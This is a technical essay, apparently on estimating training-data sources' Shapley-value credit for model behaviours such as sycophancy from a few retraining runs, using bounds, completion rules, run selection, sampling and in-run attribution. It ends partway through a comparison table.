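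| R-value | 2 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| UD-value | 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Regression, equal weights | 5.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| IC-value | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Source 3 ranks first under the R-value, ties under the UD-value and ranks last under regression and the IC-value. In a positive game, the missing value lies between 2 and 4. The R-value sets it to 2 and the UD-value sets it to 3, while regression and the IC-value set it above 4. Willson's and Housman's rules don't apply because the developer knows the values of some pairs but not all.

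Černý prefers the UD-value for unmeasured coalitions but shows that it violates fairness. Suppose a developer with three sources has trained on source 1 alone, on sources 1 and 2 together, and on all three, with values 0, 0 and 1. The UD-value gives sources 1 and 2 a score of 0.21 each. If the developer discards the run on the pair, source 1 rises only to 0.22 but source 2 rises to 0.39. This difference seems right for missing data, since the discarded run was the only evidence that source 2 adds nothing to source 1. The R-value ignores that evidence, giving every source 1/3 with or without the run.

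Černý compared the R-value, UD-value and IC-value on random games with three to six players. For three and four players, the comparison covered every *intersection-closed* list of known coalitions, meaning every list that also contains the overlap of any two coalitions on it. There are 2,271 such lists for four players. For five and six players, Černý sampled between 3,000 and 4,000 lists. The R-value and UD-value were usually the closest pair, and the IC-value was usually nearest to an equal split. The games' values were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the full run had an even chance of scoring below any given solo run, which makes the results less informative about data sources than about the formulas.

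The UD-value is unique if the list is intersection-closed and includes the full run. Otherwise, the equations may allow several scores. The table counts lists that include the full run.

| Players | Intersection-closed lists | Other lists with a unique UD-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | none |
| 4 | 14% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 23% |
| 6 | none in 2 million sampled | 72% |

The rising share in the last column is encouraging for random lists, but developers don't choose runs at random. With four sources, a natural choice is the nine solo, leave-one-out and full runs. Any two leave-one-out runs share two sources, and no run in the list uses only those two, so the list is not intersection-closed. It isn't one of the 15 exceptions either, because they all include a run for every pair. The UD-value therefore gives no single answer for these nine runs.

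Housman's rule does give an answer for them, but it can be wrong even when the runs determine the correct scores. In the example of the model that needs both Faroese news and English instructions, adding the four leave-one-out runs brings the total to nine. If the game is supermodular, these nine runs fix every missing value, and the programming exercises and maths problems must score zero. Housman's rule and the R-value both give each of these sources 1/12. Housman proved that no linear and symmetric rule for supermodular games gives zero to every source that provably contributes nothing, if the developer knows the solo runs, the full run and the runs of some but not all sizes in between.

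The rules can also be checked on Housman's six-player game, where 28 known values and superadditivity determine the other 35. The true Shapley values are 62 for player 1, 14 for each of players 2 to 5, and 2 for player 6. Willson's and Housman's rules both give 41, 17 and 11. The R-value gives 96, 12 and −24, although no player in this game can have a negative Shapley value. In both examples, the rules fail because they use only the known values and not what the developer believes about the game.

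### What an average over extensions takes for granted

Černý proved that, for intersection-closed lists, the UD-value is the expected Shapley value over all positive extensions, if any exist. This expectation requires a probability distribution as well as a class of games, and it treats every positive extension as equally likely.

With solo runs and a full run, that distribution is uniform over all the ways to divide D into non-negative dividends. Ten sources form 1,013 coalitions of two or more, and a uniform draw almost always spreads D thinly over hundreds of them. A source's share then has a mean of 10 per cent of D and a standard deviation of about 0.35 per cent of D, although positivity alone allows any share from 0 to 50 per cent. A developer who took the uniform distribution literally would be nearly certain of every score without having trained on a single pair, and would consider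 a behaviour that depends on one pair of sources, as in the Faroese example, almost impossible.

Bok and Černý average over the 1-convex extensions by giving each of the set's n corners equal weight. They cannot use a uniform distribution because the missing values have no lower limit, which makes the set infinitely large. They also tried including the directions in which the set is unbounded, and found that these cancel out. If the weights are read as probabilities, a single source brings the whole surplus to every coalition, and each source is equally likely to be that one.

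Under minimal information, any distribution that treats the sources alike once their solo values are set aside has a mean of v(i) + D/n, whether it favours pairs, triples or the grand coalition. This result depends on the assumption that no source is more likely than another to take part in the overlap. In the sycophancy example the developer has good reason to doubt that assumption, because role-play dialogues, customer-service transcripts and forum advice are all conversations and the maths problems are not. If the three conversational sources overlap only with one another and share the 0.25 equally, they score 0.217, 0.167 and 0.117, and the maths problems score 0.10, more than two and a half times the 0.0375 that equal surplus division gives them.

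## Which extra training run narrows the intervals most

Training on a missing coalition replaces the completion rule's estimate of its value with a measurement. A developer who can afford one or two more runs has to choose which of the ten missing coalitions to train on.

### The utopian gap

In *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games*, Úradník and colleagues suppose each player claims the highest Shapley value it could have in any superadditive extension. The *utopian gap* is the sum of these claims minus v(N). In the Faroese example, the claims are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, which sum to 1.00. The full run is worth 0.60, so the gap is 0.40.

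The gap also follows directly from the upper and lower games. In the game behind source i's claim, coalitions with i take their upper values and the others their lower values, so adding up the claims counts upper(S) once for each member of S and subtracts lower(S) once for each source outside it. With the Shapley weights, both counts come to 1/C(n, |S|), so

utopian gap = Σ over missing S of [ upper(S) − lower(S) ] / C(n, |S|)

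For each number of sources s, the formula averages the uncertainty over the C(n, s) coalitions of that size, then adds up the averages. Under minimal information, every missing coalition has an uncertainty of D and n − 2 sizes are missing, so the gap is (n − 2)D, or 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 again.

For overlapping sources, the same sum equals the gap between v(N) and the total of the lowest possible scores. In the sycophancy example, the lowest possible scores under subadditivity add up to 0.10, which is 0.50 below v(N), and (n − 2)O is also 0.50.

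### What a single run can close

A run reduces the uncertainty about other coalitions as well as its own. Suppose the developer has four sources and minimal information, and trains on three of them. If the three have a surplus of t, their own uncertainty disappears, and none of the three pairs among them can have a surplus above t. The run closes

D/4 + (D − t)/2 = 3D/4 − t/2

If the developer instead trains on two sources and finds a surplus of p, the lower limits of the two triples that contain the pair rise by p, and the upper limit of the opposite pair falls by p. That run narrows the intervals by D/6 + 2p/3.

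A leave-one-out run therefore narrows the gap by between D/4 and 3D/4, and a run on a pair narrows it by between D/6 and 5D/6. For the model that follows Faroese instructions only after training on both Faroese news and English instructions, D = 1 and the gap is 2. Training on only those two sources narrows the gap by 0.83, the most that any single run can. Training on only the programming exercises and maths problems narrows it by 0.17. Leaving out the Faroese news narrows it by 0.75, and leaving out the maths problems narrows it by 0.25. Training on a pair is the best choice for a developer who already suspects which pair matters. Otherwise, leaving out the source that seems most involved in the surplus makes more sense.

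### Choosing several runs in advance or one at a time

Úradník and colleagues assume that the developer knows a *prior*, a probability distribution over games from which the real game is drawn. They compare three ways of choosing runs.

- *Offline optimal* search draws sample games from the prior, tries every possible set of t extra runs on them, and picks the set with the smallest average gap.
- *Offline greedy* search adds one run at a time, always the one that reduces the average gap most given the runs already chosen.
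- The online method looks at each result before choosing the next run. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a small neural network on simulated games, with the negative of the gap as its reward.

Exact search quickly becomes impractical as the number of players grows. With five players, there are 25 missing coalitions, and finding the best sets of up to twelve runs took about 60 hours using only ten sample games. Six players leave 56 missing coalitions, and the search was estimated to take more than 100 years.

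Greedy search takes far less computation, but an early choice can leave it with a wider gap later. In one example with four players, an owner and three workers, a coalition is worth the number of workers in it if it includes the owner, and nothing otherwise. If we scale the full value to 1, the gap starts at 2. After three greedy runs, two on triples and one on a pair, the gap is 0.556, and no other set of three runs makes it smaller. The fourth greedy run reduces it to 0.389. Running all four triples would have reduced it to 0.333, but greedy search had already used one of its four runs on the pair.

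Greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best possible reduction if any given run closes less of the gap when more runs have already been done. Úradník and colleagues proved that this condition holds for up to four players and can fail for five. Suppose a factory has owner 1 and workers 2 to 5, and the developer has measured {1,2,3} and {1,4} in addition to the minimal information, which leaves a gap of 8.6. Measuring {1,2} would close 0.5 of the gap and measuring {1,2,3,5} would close 0.7, but measuring both would close 1.3. The extra 0.1 arises because the difference between the two values limits how much workers 3 and 5 can be worth as a pair.

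### How quickly the gap closed in simulated games

The main experiments used two kinds of five-player game. One was the factory game with a randomly chosen owner, where the gap starts at 12. A comparable set of training data would have one source that teaches a language and four instruction sets that each add the same amount once the model knows the language. The other kind was random monotone supermodular games, scaled so that the gap starts at 3. The experiments also included two "oracle" methods, which saw the true game before choosing, to show how well an online method could do.

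In the factory games, every method did considerably better than random choice, and the greedy versions did about as well as the optimal ones. The offline methods mostly chose coalitions of four. The oracles also used smaller ones early on, because their choices could depend on which player was the owner. PPO began like the offline methods and came close to the oracles once it had some results to use.

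In the supermodular games, the gap shrank by about 99 per cent within five runs, and the methods again tended to select coalitions of size n − 1. With four players, the four leave-one-out runs closed about 99 per cent of the gap. For four to nine players, the gap remaining after all n leave-one-out runs was small and shrank as players were added. Úradník and colleagues suggest that a number of runs proportional to n captures most of the information about a supermodular game.

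I doubt that this carries over to data sources, because the 99 per cent depends heavily on which games the sampler produces. With four players, closing 99 per cent of a gap of 2D leaves 0.02D. After the leave-one-out runs, a pair's surplus can range from zero to the smaller of the surpluses of the two triples that contain it, and the remaining gap is the average of these upper limits. For that average to be only 0.02D, nearly the whole surplus must vanish when almost any one player leaves, so the sampled games were mostly ones in which every player was needed.

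Suppose instead that every pair of sources contributes equally to the surplus, which also makes the game supermodular. Each leave-one-out run then retains a share (n − 2)/n of the surplus, and after all n runs a share (n − 3)/n of the gap remains. That is 25 per cent for four sources and 70 per cent for ten. These calculations, like the experiments, use only superadditivity to set the bounds, so a developer who is sure the game is supermodular could narrow them further.

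### The same experiment with overlapping sources

Černý and colleagues repeated the exercise for subadditive games with five and ten players, but minimised the sum of the gaps between upper and lower limits without the Shapley weights. For ten sources, this favours runs that narrow the intervals for middle-sized coalitions, since 252 of the 1,012 missing coalitions have five members and only ten have nine. A developer who wants to assign credit should use the Shapley weights.

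They sampled three kinds of game. The first was random supermodular games with the signs reversed, which makes them submodular and decreasing. In the second, a coalition's value was the largest of six random additive scores. The third was coverage games, in which each player held a random subset of 2n items. For the last two, they also assumed monotonicity when computing the bounds.

Random choice did reasonably well in all three, and greedy search did substantially better. With five players, greedy search was nearly optimal, and PPO did slightly better, occasionally beating the best fixed plan because it could react to results. With ten players, PPO did worse than greedy search, which Černý and colleagues attribute to the huge number of coalitions it had to choose from. Greedy search took one minute for five players and 20 hours for ten, which is little compared with the time needed to train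 language models.

They plot the reductions but give no figure comparable to the 99 per cent. Deliberate choice helped most in the sign-reversed supermodular games, as the mirror-image result would lead us to expect. Its advantage over random choice grew with the number of players, because random runs became less informative. For coverage games, which are closer to overlapping web crawls, Černý and colleagues also compared greedy search with the queries made by an older approximation algorithm. They measured the largest ratio between any coalition's upper and lower limits. With five players and about 11 queries, the ratio was 1.44 for greedy search and 1.78 for the older algorithm's queries. With ten players and about 42 queries, the ratios were almost equal, at 2.23 and 2.24, so some coalition's upper limit was still more than twice its lower limit.

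### Leave-one-out runs in the sycophancy example

Let m_i be the loss from removing source i from the full mix, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). In a submodular game, the first of the n terms in the source's Shapley value is v(i), the last is m_i, and the others lie between the two, so

[ v(i) + (n − 1)m_i ] / n ≤ φ_i ≤ [ (n − 1)v(i) + m_i ] / n

Suppose the developer trains the four leave-one-out models and finds losses of 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02. For the role-play dialogues, the formula gives 0.165 to 0.255. The five earlier runs already gave a lower bound of 0.175 under monotone submodularity, so the combined interval is 0.175 to 0.255. The table's fourth column gives the combined intervals for all four sources.

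| Source | Loss when removed | Five runs | Nine runs, by formula | Nine runs, by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, role-play dialogues | 0.12 | 0.175 to 0.30 | 0.175 to 0.255 | 0.210 to 0.231 |
| 2, customer-service transcripts | 0.08 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.2075 | 0.164 to 0.186 |
| 3, forum advice | 0.06 | 0.0875 to 0.20 | 0.095 to 0.165 | 0.128 to 0.152 |
| 4, maths problems | 0.02 | 0.029 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.050 to 0.078 |

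The intervals in the last column are much narrower because the linear programs use all nine runs at once, while the formula treats one source at a time. Only the values of the six pairs are still unknown, and submodularity constrains them: a source's separate overlaps with two partners cannot add up to more than the total overlap among all three. For example, the three sources other than the role-play dialogues have a total overlap of only 0.07, so no two of them can overlap by more than that. The intervals in the last column don't touch, so the nine runs are enough to rank all four sources. The formula alone would leave the order of the top three undetermined.

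The runs also test the assumptions. A loss larger than the source's solo value would have refuted submodularity, but no loss is that large. The role-play dialogues keep only 40 per cent of their solo effect in the full mix, so an assumption that every source keeps at least half would have been wrong.

Solo and leave-one-out runs also work well together because Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(N∖S) between a coalition and its complement. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses this property. The complement of a solo run is a leave-one-out run, so these runs complete four of the differences, and the full run and the baseline complete a fifth. The scores in the running example then depend on three unknown numbers: v(12) − v(34), v(13) − v(24) and v(14) − v(23). If the developer trains on one more pair, the natural next run is the opposite pair, which completes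 one of these differences.

### When runs differ in cost

Both sets of experiments assume that every query takes the same amount of compute. That is true if every run has the same number of training steps. If compute is proportional to data, a leave-one-out run for ten equal sources takes 0.9 times the compute of a full run, and a two-source run takes 0.2 times.

Comparing runs by compute rather than by number can change the choice considerably. Suppose again that the surplus comes equally from all pairs of ten sources, so that the gap starts at 8D. The first leave-one-out run narrows the gap by 0.80D, and a first run on a pair narrows it by 0.12D. The leave-one-out run therefore narrows the gap about 6.5 times as much per run, but only about 1.5 times as much per unit of compute. A developer with a good guess about which pair matters is then usually better off testing that pair.

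When the sources differ in size, leaving out the largest one takes the least compute. If the four sycophancy sources have 21,000, 16,000, 12,000 and 5,000 examples, a run without the role-play dialogues takes 0.61 of the compute of a full run, and a run without the maths problems takes 0.91. With the losses above and only subadditivity assumed, leaving out the role-play dialogues first would narrow the intervals by 0.153 of the initial 0.50, and leaving out the maths problems would narrow them by 0.103. The role-play run narrows them more here because the largest source has the most overlap with the rest.

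A developer can train a fixed list of models in parallel, but with an online method must wait for each result before choosing the next run. When each run takes weeks, the fixed list may be the better plan even if it narrows the intervals slightly less.

### When nobody knows the prior

The assumption of a known prior is harder to defend. Úradník and colleagues give the example of an engineer who knows from earlier projects which features tend to matter. A developer with a new mix of data sources may have no earlier games to learn from, and certainly won't have the thousands of simulated games that PPO needs.

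The prior affects only the choice of runs. A bad prior wastes compute, but the intervals remain correct as long as the real game has the assumed property, such as subadditivity. Černý and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, a lower limit may end up above the corresponding upper limit. This would be useful to a developer because it would show that the assumption is false.

The choice of the next run can also depend on earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here treats similar coalitions as likely to have similar values. Each source has its own factor, estimated from the results so far, and the similarity of two coalitions falls by that factor if only one of them contains the source. The model gives a normal distribution for every missing value and, because the Shapley value is linear, for every score. The method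 then picks the run expected to reduce the uncertainty about the scores most. It re-estimates the factors after every run, because the measured values would not affect this choice if the factors stayed fixed.

In tests with 8 to 101 players, including games for valuing training data, this approach gave more accurate scores than fixed sampling schemes when only a few evaluations were used. But it produces a probability distribution that depends on the statistical model, without the kind of guarantee the bounds give. With four sources and five runs, the estimated factors would also be based on very little evidence.

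The type of statistical model can matter a great deal. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tested several on 12 groups of data, using values from retrained models. For each statistical model, it picked the three groups with the highest estimated Shapley values and checked whether they supplied all three relations that the task required. A regression with interactions among up to three groups succeeded 75 per cent of the time with 64 observations but only 20 per cent with 160. The paper reports 60 per cent for its own method with 160 observations. A developer who compared the methods at one budget could easily choose the wrong one for another.

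### When every run includes the same source

Černý and Grabisch derived bounds that apply when a developer knows the value of every coalition that contains source i, such as a main web crawl, and of no other coalition.

If the game is monotone, source i's score is highest when the other sources are worth nothing without it. The score is then the average, over the n coalition sizes, of the mean value of the coalitions that include i. It is lowest when the other sources do just as well without i, so that i contributes only when it comes first, which gives v(i)/n. (The paper prints v(i), which is correct for positive games but too high for monotone ones.)

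Suppose the developer of the sycophantic model had trained on all eight coalitions that include the role-play dialogues, and the values were 0.30 for the dialogues alone; 0.48, 0.45 and 0.38 with one other source; 0.58, 0.54 and 0.52 with two others; and 0.60 with all three others. Under monotonicity, the dialogues' score lies between 0.075 and 0.471. This interval is wider than the 0.104 to 0.358 from the solo runs and the full run, although it takes eight runs instead of five. For the maths problems, the eight runs give 0.023 to 0.256, only slightly narrower than the earlier 0.025 to 0.267.

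If the developer takes the model trained on the role-play dialogues as the baseline, the eight runs give a complete game for the other three sources. Their Shapley values can then be calculated exactly, without assumptions about overlap or monotonicity. They are 0.135 for the customer-service transcripts, 0.11 for the forum advice and 0.055 for the maths problems. These values divide up only the 0.30 that the three sources add to the dialogues, so the dialogues themselves get no score.

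## Other ways to estimate the missing runs

Bounds and completion rules suit developers who can do about as many retraining runs as they have data sources. Most research on Shapley values for training data instead assumes a budget for either hundreds of small models or a single large one. The resulting methods often come with error figures, which mean different things for different methods.

### Sampling arrival orders

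The standard estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value. The developer draws a random order of the sources, trains on the first source, then on the first two, and so on, and records how much each source adds. The estimate for a source is the average amount it adds over m random orders. With ten sources, each order takes nine new runs, because the tenth run uses all the sources and is the same for every order.

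Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, worked out how many orders guarantee a given accuracy. If a source's marginal contributions lie in a range of width r, its estimate is within ε of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If the developer instead knows that the contributions' variance is at most σ², then m ≥ σ²/(δε²) samples are enough. Earlier work relied on the central limit theorem, which usually gives a smaller sample size. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem is exact only for infinitely many samples, and that nobody knows how large the error is for a finite number.

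Suppose a developer with ten sources wants a score to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95 per cent probability.

| Known about the source's marginal contributions | Orders | Runs | Distinct coalitions among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lie between 0 and 1 | 738 | 6,643 | 997 |
| They lie between 0 and 0.30 | 67 | 604 | 368 |
| Their standard deviation is at most 0.10 | 80 | 721 | 415 |

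The first row requires more than six times the 1,023 runs that would give the exact answer. A sensible developer would store each result to avoid training on the same coalition twice. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a sampling method whose computation depends on the number of distinct coalitions rather than the number of draws. Even with stored results, 738 orders would require training on nearly every coalition. The second row applies to a monotone submodular game in which no solo value exceeds 0.30. All three rows concern one source at a time. Getting all ten scores within 0.05 at once requires dividing δ by ten, which raises the 738 orders to 1,199.

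The guarantee adds little when the budget is small. Two orders take 19 runs and give a margin of error of ±0.29 in the second case, where the assumption already places the score between 0 and 0.30. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Maleki and colleagues also propose sampling each coalition size separately. This works well with solo and leave-one-out runs, which leave only eight of a source's ten terms to sample.

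### Predicting the missing values

Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, use the sampled runs to train a small neural network that predicts a coalition's value from a list of zeros and ones marking its members. They then use the predictions for coalitions that have no training run. In one test, the players were 15 examples from a dataset of iris flowers. Training the network on about 500 of the 32,768 coalitions reduced the error in the Shapley values well below that of sampling alone.

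Their error bound is the usual sampling bound plus a term γcn, where γ is the share of values that are predictions and c depends on the network's errors. Adding more predictions does not remove this term. They argue that it is negligible when the errors are spread evenly over the coalitions, because most of the errors then cancel. A network that overestimates the value of every coalition containing both role-play dialogues and customer-service transcripts would violate that condition, and the developer would have to train on some of those coalitions to detect the problem.

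A simpler model of the game needs fewer runs. A game is *k-additive* if no coalition of more than k sources has a nonzero dividend, so a 2-additive game has only solo values and pairwise interactions. With ten sources, there are 55 numbers to estimate for k = 2 and 175 for k = 3, instead of 1,023. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) fits such a game to sampled coalitions by weighted least squares and reports its Shapley values. A coalition of s sources has weight 1/C(n − 2, s − 1), and the scores must add up to v(N).

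They prove that, with these weights and k up to 3, a fit to every coalition gives the exact Shapley values, even if the game is far from k-additive. They know of no guarantee for a sample of coalitions. In their experiments, the players were features of a model's input, and for two of the datasets, evaluating each coalition required training a new random forest. Fits with k = 1 or 2 were too rigid and approached the true scores slowly, so they prefer k = 3. At very small budgets, some other methods had lower errors.

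For the sycophancy example with nine runs (solo, leave-one-out and full), the 2-additive fit is easy to work out by hand. In a 2-additive game, a source's Shapley value is halfway between its solo value and the loss from removing it. For the role-play dialogues that is (0.30 + 0.12)/2 = 0.21. The four midpoints add up to 0.565 instead of 0.60, so the game is not exactly 2-additive, and least squares divides the missing 0.035 equally among the four sources. The resulting scores are 0.219, 0.174, 0.139 and 0.069. All four lie inside the intervals that the linear programs gave for the same nine runs under submodularity. The fit in effect assumes that each source's missing gap at size 2 is the average of its gaps at sizes 1 and 3. This is a milder assumption than the completion rules made with five runs, because they had to extrapolate from size 1 alone.

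The Gaussian process that helped choose the next run can also supply estimates with error bands. ShapleyOG, a faster version of that method, starts from the solo, leave-one-out and full runs, then adds coalitions in complementary pairs. Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, again mostly input features. Its average error across the games was the lowest of all the methods at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes matched the best rival with half as many evaluations. These results cover the accuracy of the estimates but not whether the error bands have the right width.

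The width of the 95 per cent band depends heavily on β, the assumed correlation between the values of two coalitions that differ by one source. Suppose each value has a standard deviation of 0.30 before any runs. With the same nine runs, β = 0.8 gives the role-play dialogues a score of 0.218 and a band from 0.198 to 0.238. With β = 0.5 the score hardly changes, at 0.214, but the band runs from 0.144 to 0.284. The method has to estimate β from the runs, and nine runs provide little evidence for that estimate.

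### Sources that differ mainly in size

*DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) presents an estimator for whole datasets. It assumes that a coalition's value depends on a single quantity, such as its total number of examples. When many sources are placed in a random order, the amount of data before source i is spread almost evenly between none and all of it. The developer can therefore average over evenly spaced amounts of data instead of over all coalitions.

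Suppose the four sycophancy sources had 21,000, 16,000, 12,000 and 5,000 examples of interchangeable text, and we estimated the value of any amount by linear interpolation between the measured points. The other three sources average 11,000 examples, so we add source 1 to 0, 11,000, 22,000 and 33,000 examples. The value rises by 0.30, 0.214, 0.191 and 0.191, or 0.224 on average. This agrees with the narrow interval of about 0.22 to 0.23 that the concave additive class gave for the same sizes.

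Garrido-Lucero and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the Shapley value as the number of sources grows for datasets drawn from the same distribution, for linear regression with a different noise level for each owner, and for regression that splits the inputs into bins. Their work is meant for owners with similar tasks, where the best prediction for a given input is the same for everybody. The sycophancy example does not fit, because role-play dialogues and worked maths problems may teach opposite responses to a mistaken user.

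They also warn against scoring a dataset by adding up the scores of its examples. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the training data includes both example x and example y. Dataset 1 contains x, dataset 2 contains y, and dataset 3 contains two copies of y. If each dataset is a player, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, with datasets 2 and 3 equal because the second copy of y has no effect. If each example is a player, x gets 3/4 and each copy of y gets 1/12, so dataset 3's total is twice dataset 2's. An owner paid according to these totals could therefore earn more by duplicating data.

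### Training only on small coalitions

Training on small coalitions takes less compute, and these coalitions arguably matter most. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument on the stability of learning algorithms. For a well-behaved loss function, adding one example to a training set of size k changes the loss by at most a constant divided by k. Marginal contributions to large coalitions are therefore small, and a few samples are enough to estimate them. Models trained on tiny coalitions are erratic, so marginal contributions to those coalitions are harder to estimate from a few samples.

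The *δ-Shapley* value averages a source's marginal contributions only over coalitions within a band of sizes. In one version the band runs from 20 to 30 per cent of the full dataset, and in another from a third to two thirds. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 with those from ordinary sampling and were up to 9.9 times faster to compute. For an image classifier that started from a pretrained network, coalitions of about 20 examples gave a correlation of 0.84 in a quarter of the time. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which also starts from a capable model.

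But the players in these tests were single examples, and the stability argument doesn't carry over to whole sources. Removing the role-play dialogues from the full mix, for example, takes away 39 per cent of the data and changes the sycophancy rate by 12 points. Ignoring the large coalitions also biases the scores when sources overlap. In a submodular game, where a source's contribution never rises as the coalition grows, an average over small coalitions is at least as large as the true score, so the scores of overlapping sources would add up to more than v(N).

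Small coalitions don't necessarily save much compute either. With ten sources of equal size and compute proportional to data, training on all 45 pairs takes as much compute as nine runs on the full data, the same as the ten leave-one-out runs.

### Credit from a single run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which needs no retraining. It treats each step of one training run as a small game and adds up the credit across steps.

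At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient g_z for each example z, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on z rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a small distance η against the sum of these gradients. The players are the examples in the batch. The value of a subset is how much the loss on a chosen test text would fall if only that subset had contributed to the step, with everything before the step unchanged from the real run.

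Calculating this value directly for every subset would take far too long. But a single step is small, so a Taylor expansion approximates it well. To first order, the fall in test loss is η times the sum of the dot products between the test gradient g_test and the gradients of the examples. This is an additive game, in which each example's Shapley value is simply its own term:

credit of z = η × (g_test · g_z)

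An example gets positive credit if it pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the test text. The second-order version subtracts a term for interactions within the batch:

credit of z = η × (g_test · g_z) − (η²/2) × g_zᵀ H (sum of all gradients in the batch)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. If the batch includes several copies of z, this term lowers the credit of each. For example, let the model have one parameter w, which starts at 0, and let the test loss be (w − 1)²/2. Two identical examples each have gradient −1, and η = 0.1. The step moves w to 0.2 and reduces the loss by 0.18. First-order credit is 0.10 each, which is slightly too much, and second-order credit is 0.09 each, which is exact.

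By the additivity axiom, the credit for the whole run is the sum of the credits for its steps, and Wang and colleagues get a source's credit by adding up the credits of its documents. The first-order version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, because the dot products can reuse quantities the gradient computation already produces. The second-order version takes about twice as long. On GPT-2, with outliers discarded, the approximation error per step was generally below 10 per cent for the first-order version and 4 per cent for the second-order one.

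They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of text from many domains. For a mathematical test text, papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data. General web pages had positive credit for the first few steps, then fell below zero and settled near zero. Wang and colleagues think that general text teaches the basics of language early and matters less later. They also checked how often the 1,000 documents with the most credit came from the same domain as the test text, adjusting for the size of the domain:

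| Domain of the test text | In-Run Data Shapley, second order | Influence function | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 50.0 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| GitHub | 29.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia | 18.9 | 5.5 | 18.6 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 16.9 | 5.7 | 72.6 |

An *influence function* uses the finished model to estimate how its loss would change if a training example had been absent from training. In-run credit did better than influence functions in all four of these domains, but simple word matching did far better than both on court opinions. The comparison tests whether a method finds relevant text, which is a weaker test than whether the text changed the model.

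One experiment did involve retraining. About 16 per cent of the documents had negative second-order credit for the Pile's own validation text. Wang and colleagues removed the documents with negative credit and trained a new model, which needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss. So the sign of the credit is informative about a large group of documents, but the experiment doesn't test whether a source with twice the credit has twice the effect.

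The developer also has to choose the test texts before training, or save intermediate checkpoints and approximate the scores from those. The metric has to be a loss, so in the sycophancy example the developer would need something like the loss on agreeing answers instead of the agreement rate. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but the GPT-2 run used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

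### What retraining measures

Wang and colleagues argue that their method does more than save compute, because retraining measures the wrong thing. A Shapley value from retraining averages over models trained on many different subsets, each with its own random initialisation and data order. It therefore describes the training algorithm, whereas people usually want to know about the particular model that a company has released. Two retraining studies of the same data may also disagree because of this randomness, while in-run credit is fixed once the run is over.

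Watson and colleagues similarly distinguish credit for a specific model from credit in expectation. The first requires a fixed order of examples, so that a coalition's run is the original run with some examples skipped. Credit in expectation requires averaging over orders, which takes many more runs. Their fixed-order version still retrains on each coalition, so a developer can ask about a particular run without giving up retraining.

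The reply to Wang and colleagues is that a claim about removing a source is a claim about a different model, and testing it requires training that model. In-run credit uses only parameters from the original run. Even when calculating a step without the role-play dialogues, it starts from the parameters of a model that has already learned from them.

In-run scores can differ greatly from retraining scores when sources depend on each other. Suppose a model trains first on all the Faroese news and then on all the English instructions, and can follow Faroese instructions only after both. If the test loss does not fall during the first stage, the news gets no credit. The instructions get all the credit because the model already knows Faroese when it trains on them. Retraining would give each source half. A developer who trusted the in-run scores and dropped the news would lose the whole behaviour.

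Berdoz and colleagues describe retraining without the data as the ground-truth definition of influence, although their own method avoids it. They take a text that the model has generated, make one copy of the model more likely to produce it and another less likely, and score each training passage by how much its loss differs between the two copies. To check the scores, they retrained after removing the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four generated texts, which was at most 0.6 per cent of a small literary corpus. The loss on the generated texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by three other methods. This supports the ranking of passages, but the method does not give a score for a source. It uses only the size of each difference, so a passage that made the text more likely and one that made it less likely would both add to the total.

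In-run credit and influence estimates are best used to decide which runs to do when the question is about removing a source. If they suggest that the role-play dialogues matter, the developer can train a model without them and check whether the behaviour changes. In-run credit may be the better measure for explaining how one existing model came to behave as it does, provided readers understand that it depends on the order of the data. Wang and colleagues found that credit per document shrank towards zero as training went on, which puts sources that come late in the schedule at a disadvantage.

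A developer can also save compute by training a smaller *proxy model* on all 15 coalitions of the four sources and using its complete game in place of the large model's. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting scores describe a different learning process. The proxies they discuss are mostly nearest-neighbour classifiers, and they say it is unclear how closely these match the original. A developer can check part of this by comparing the two models on the four solo runs and the full run. Close agreement on those five values would be reassuring, but it would not show that the small model reproduces the interactions between sources.

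### Three kinds of interval

An interval derived from an assumed class, such as the submodular games, is certain to contain the true score if the game belongs to that class. Permutation sampling gives a probabilistic interval and needs only a range or a variance for the marginal contributions. If the developer repeated the sampling many times with new arrival orders, at least 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the score. A Gaussian process gives an interval with a 95 per cent probability of containing the score, but that probability is right only if the model correctly describes how coalitions resemble one another.

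| Method | Main requirement | What its error figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Solo and full runs, and an assumed class | Certain if the game is in the class |
| Permutation sampling | Hundreds of runs for ten sources | Probability over the random draw of orders |
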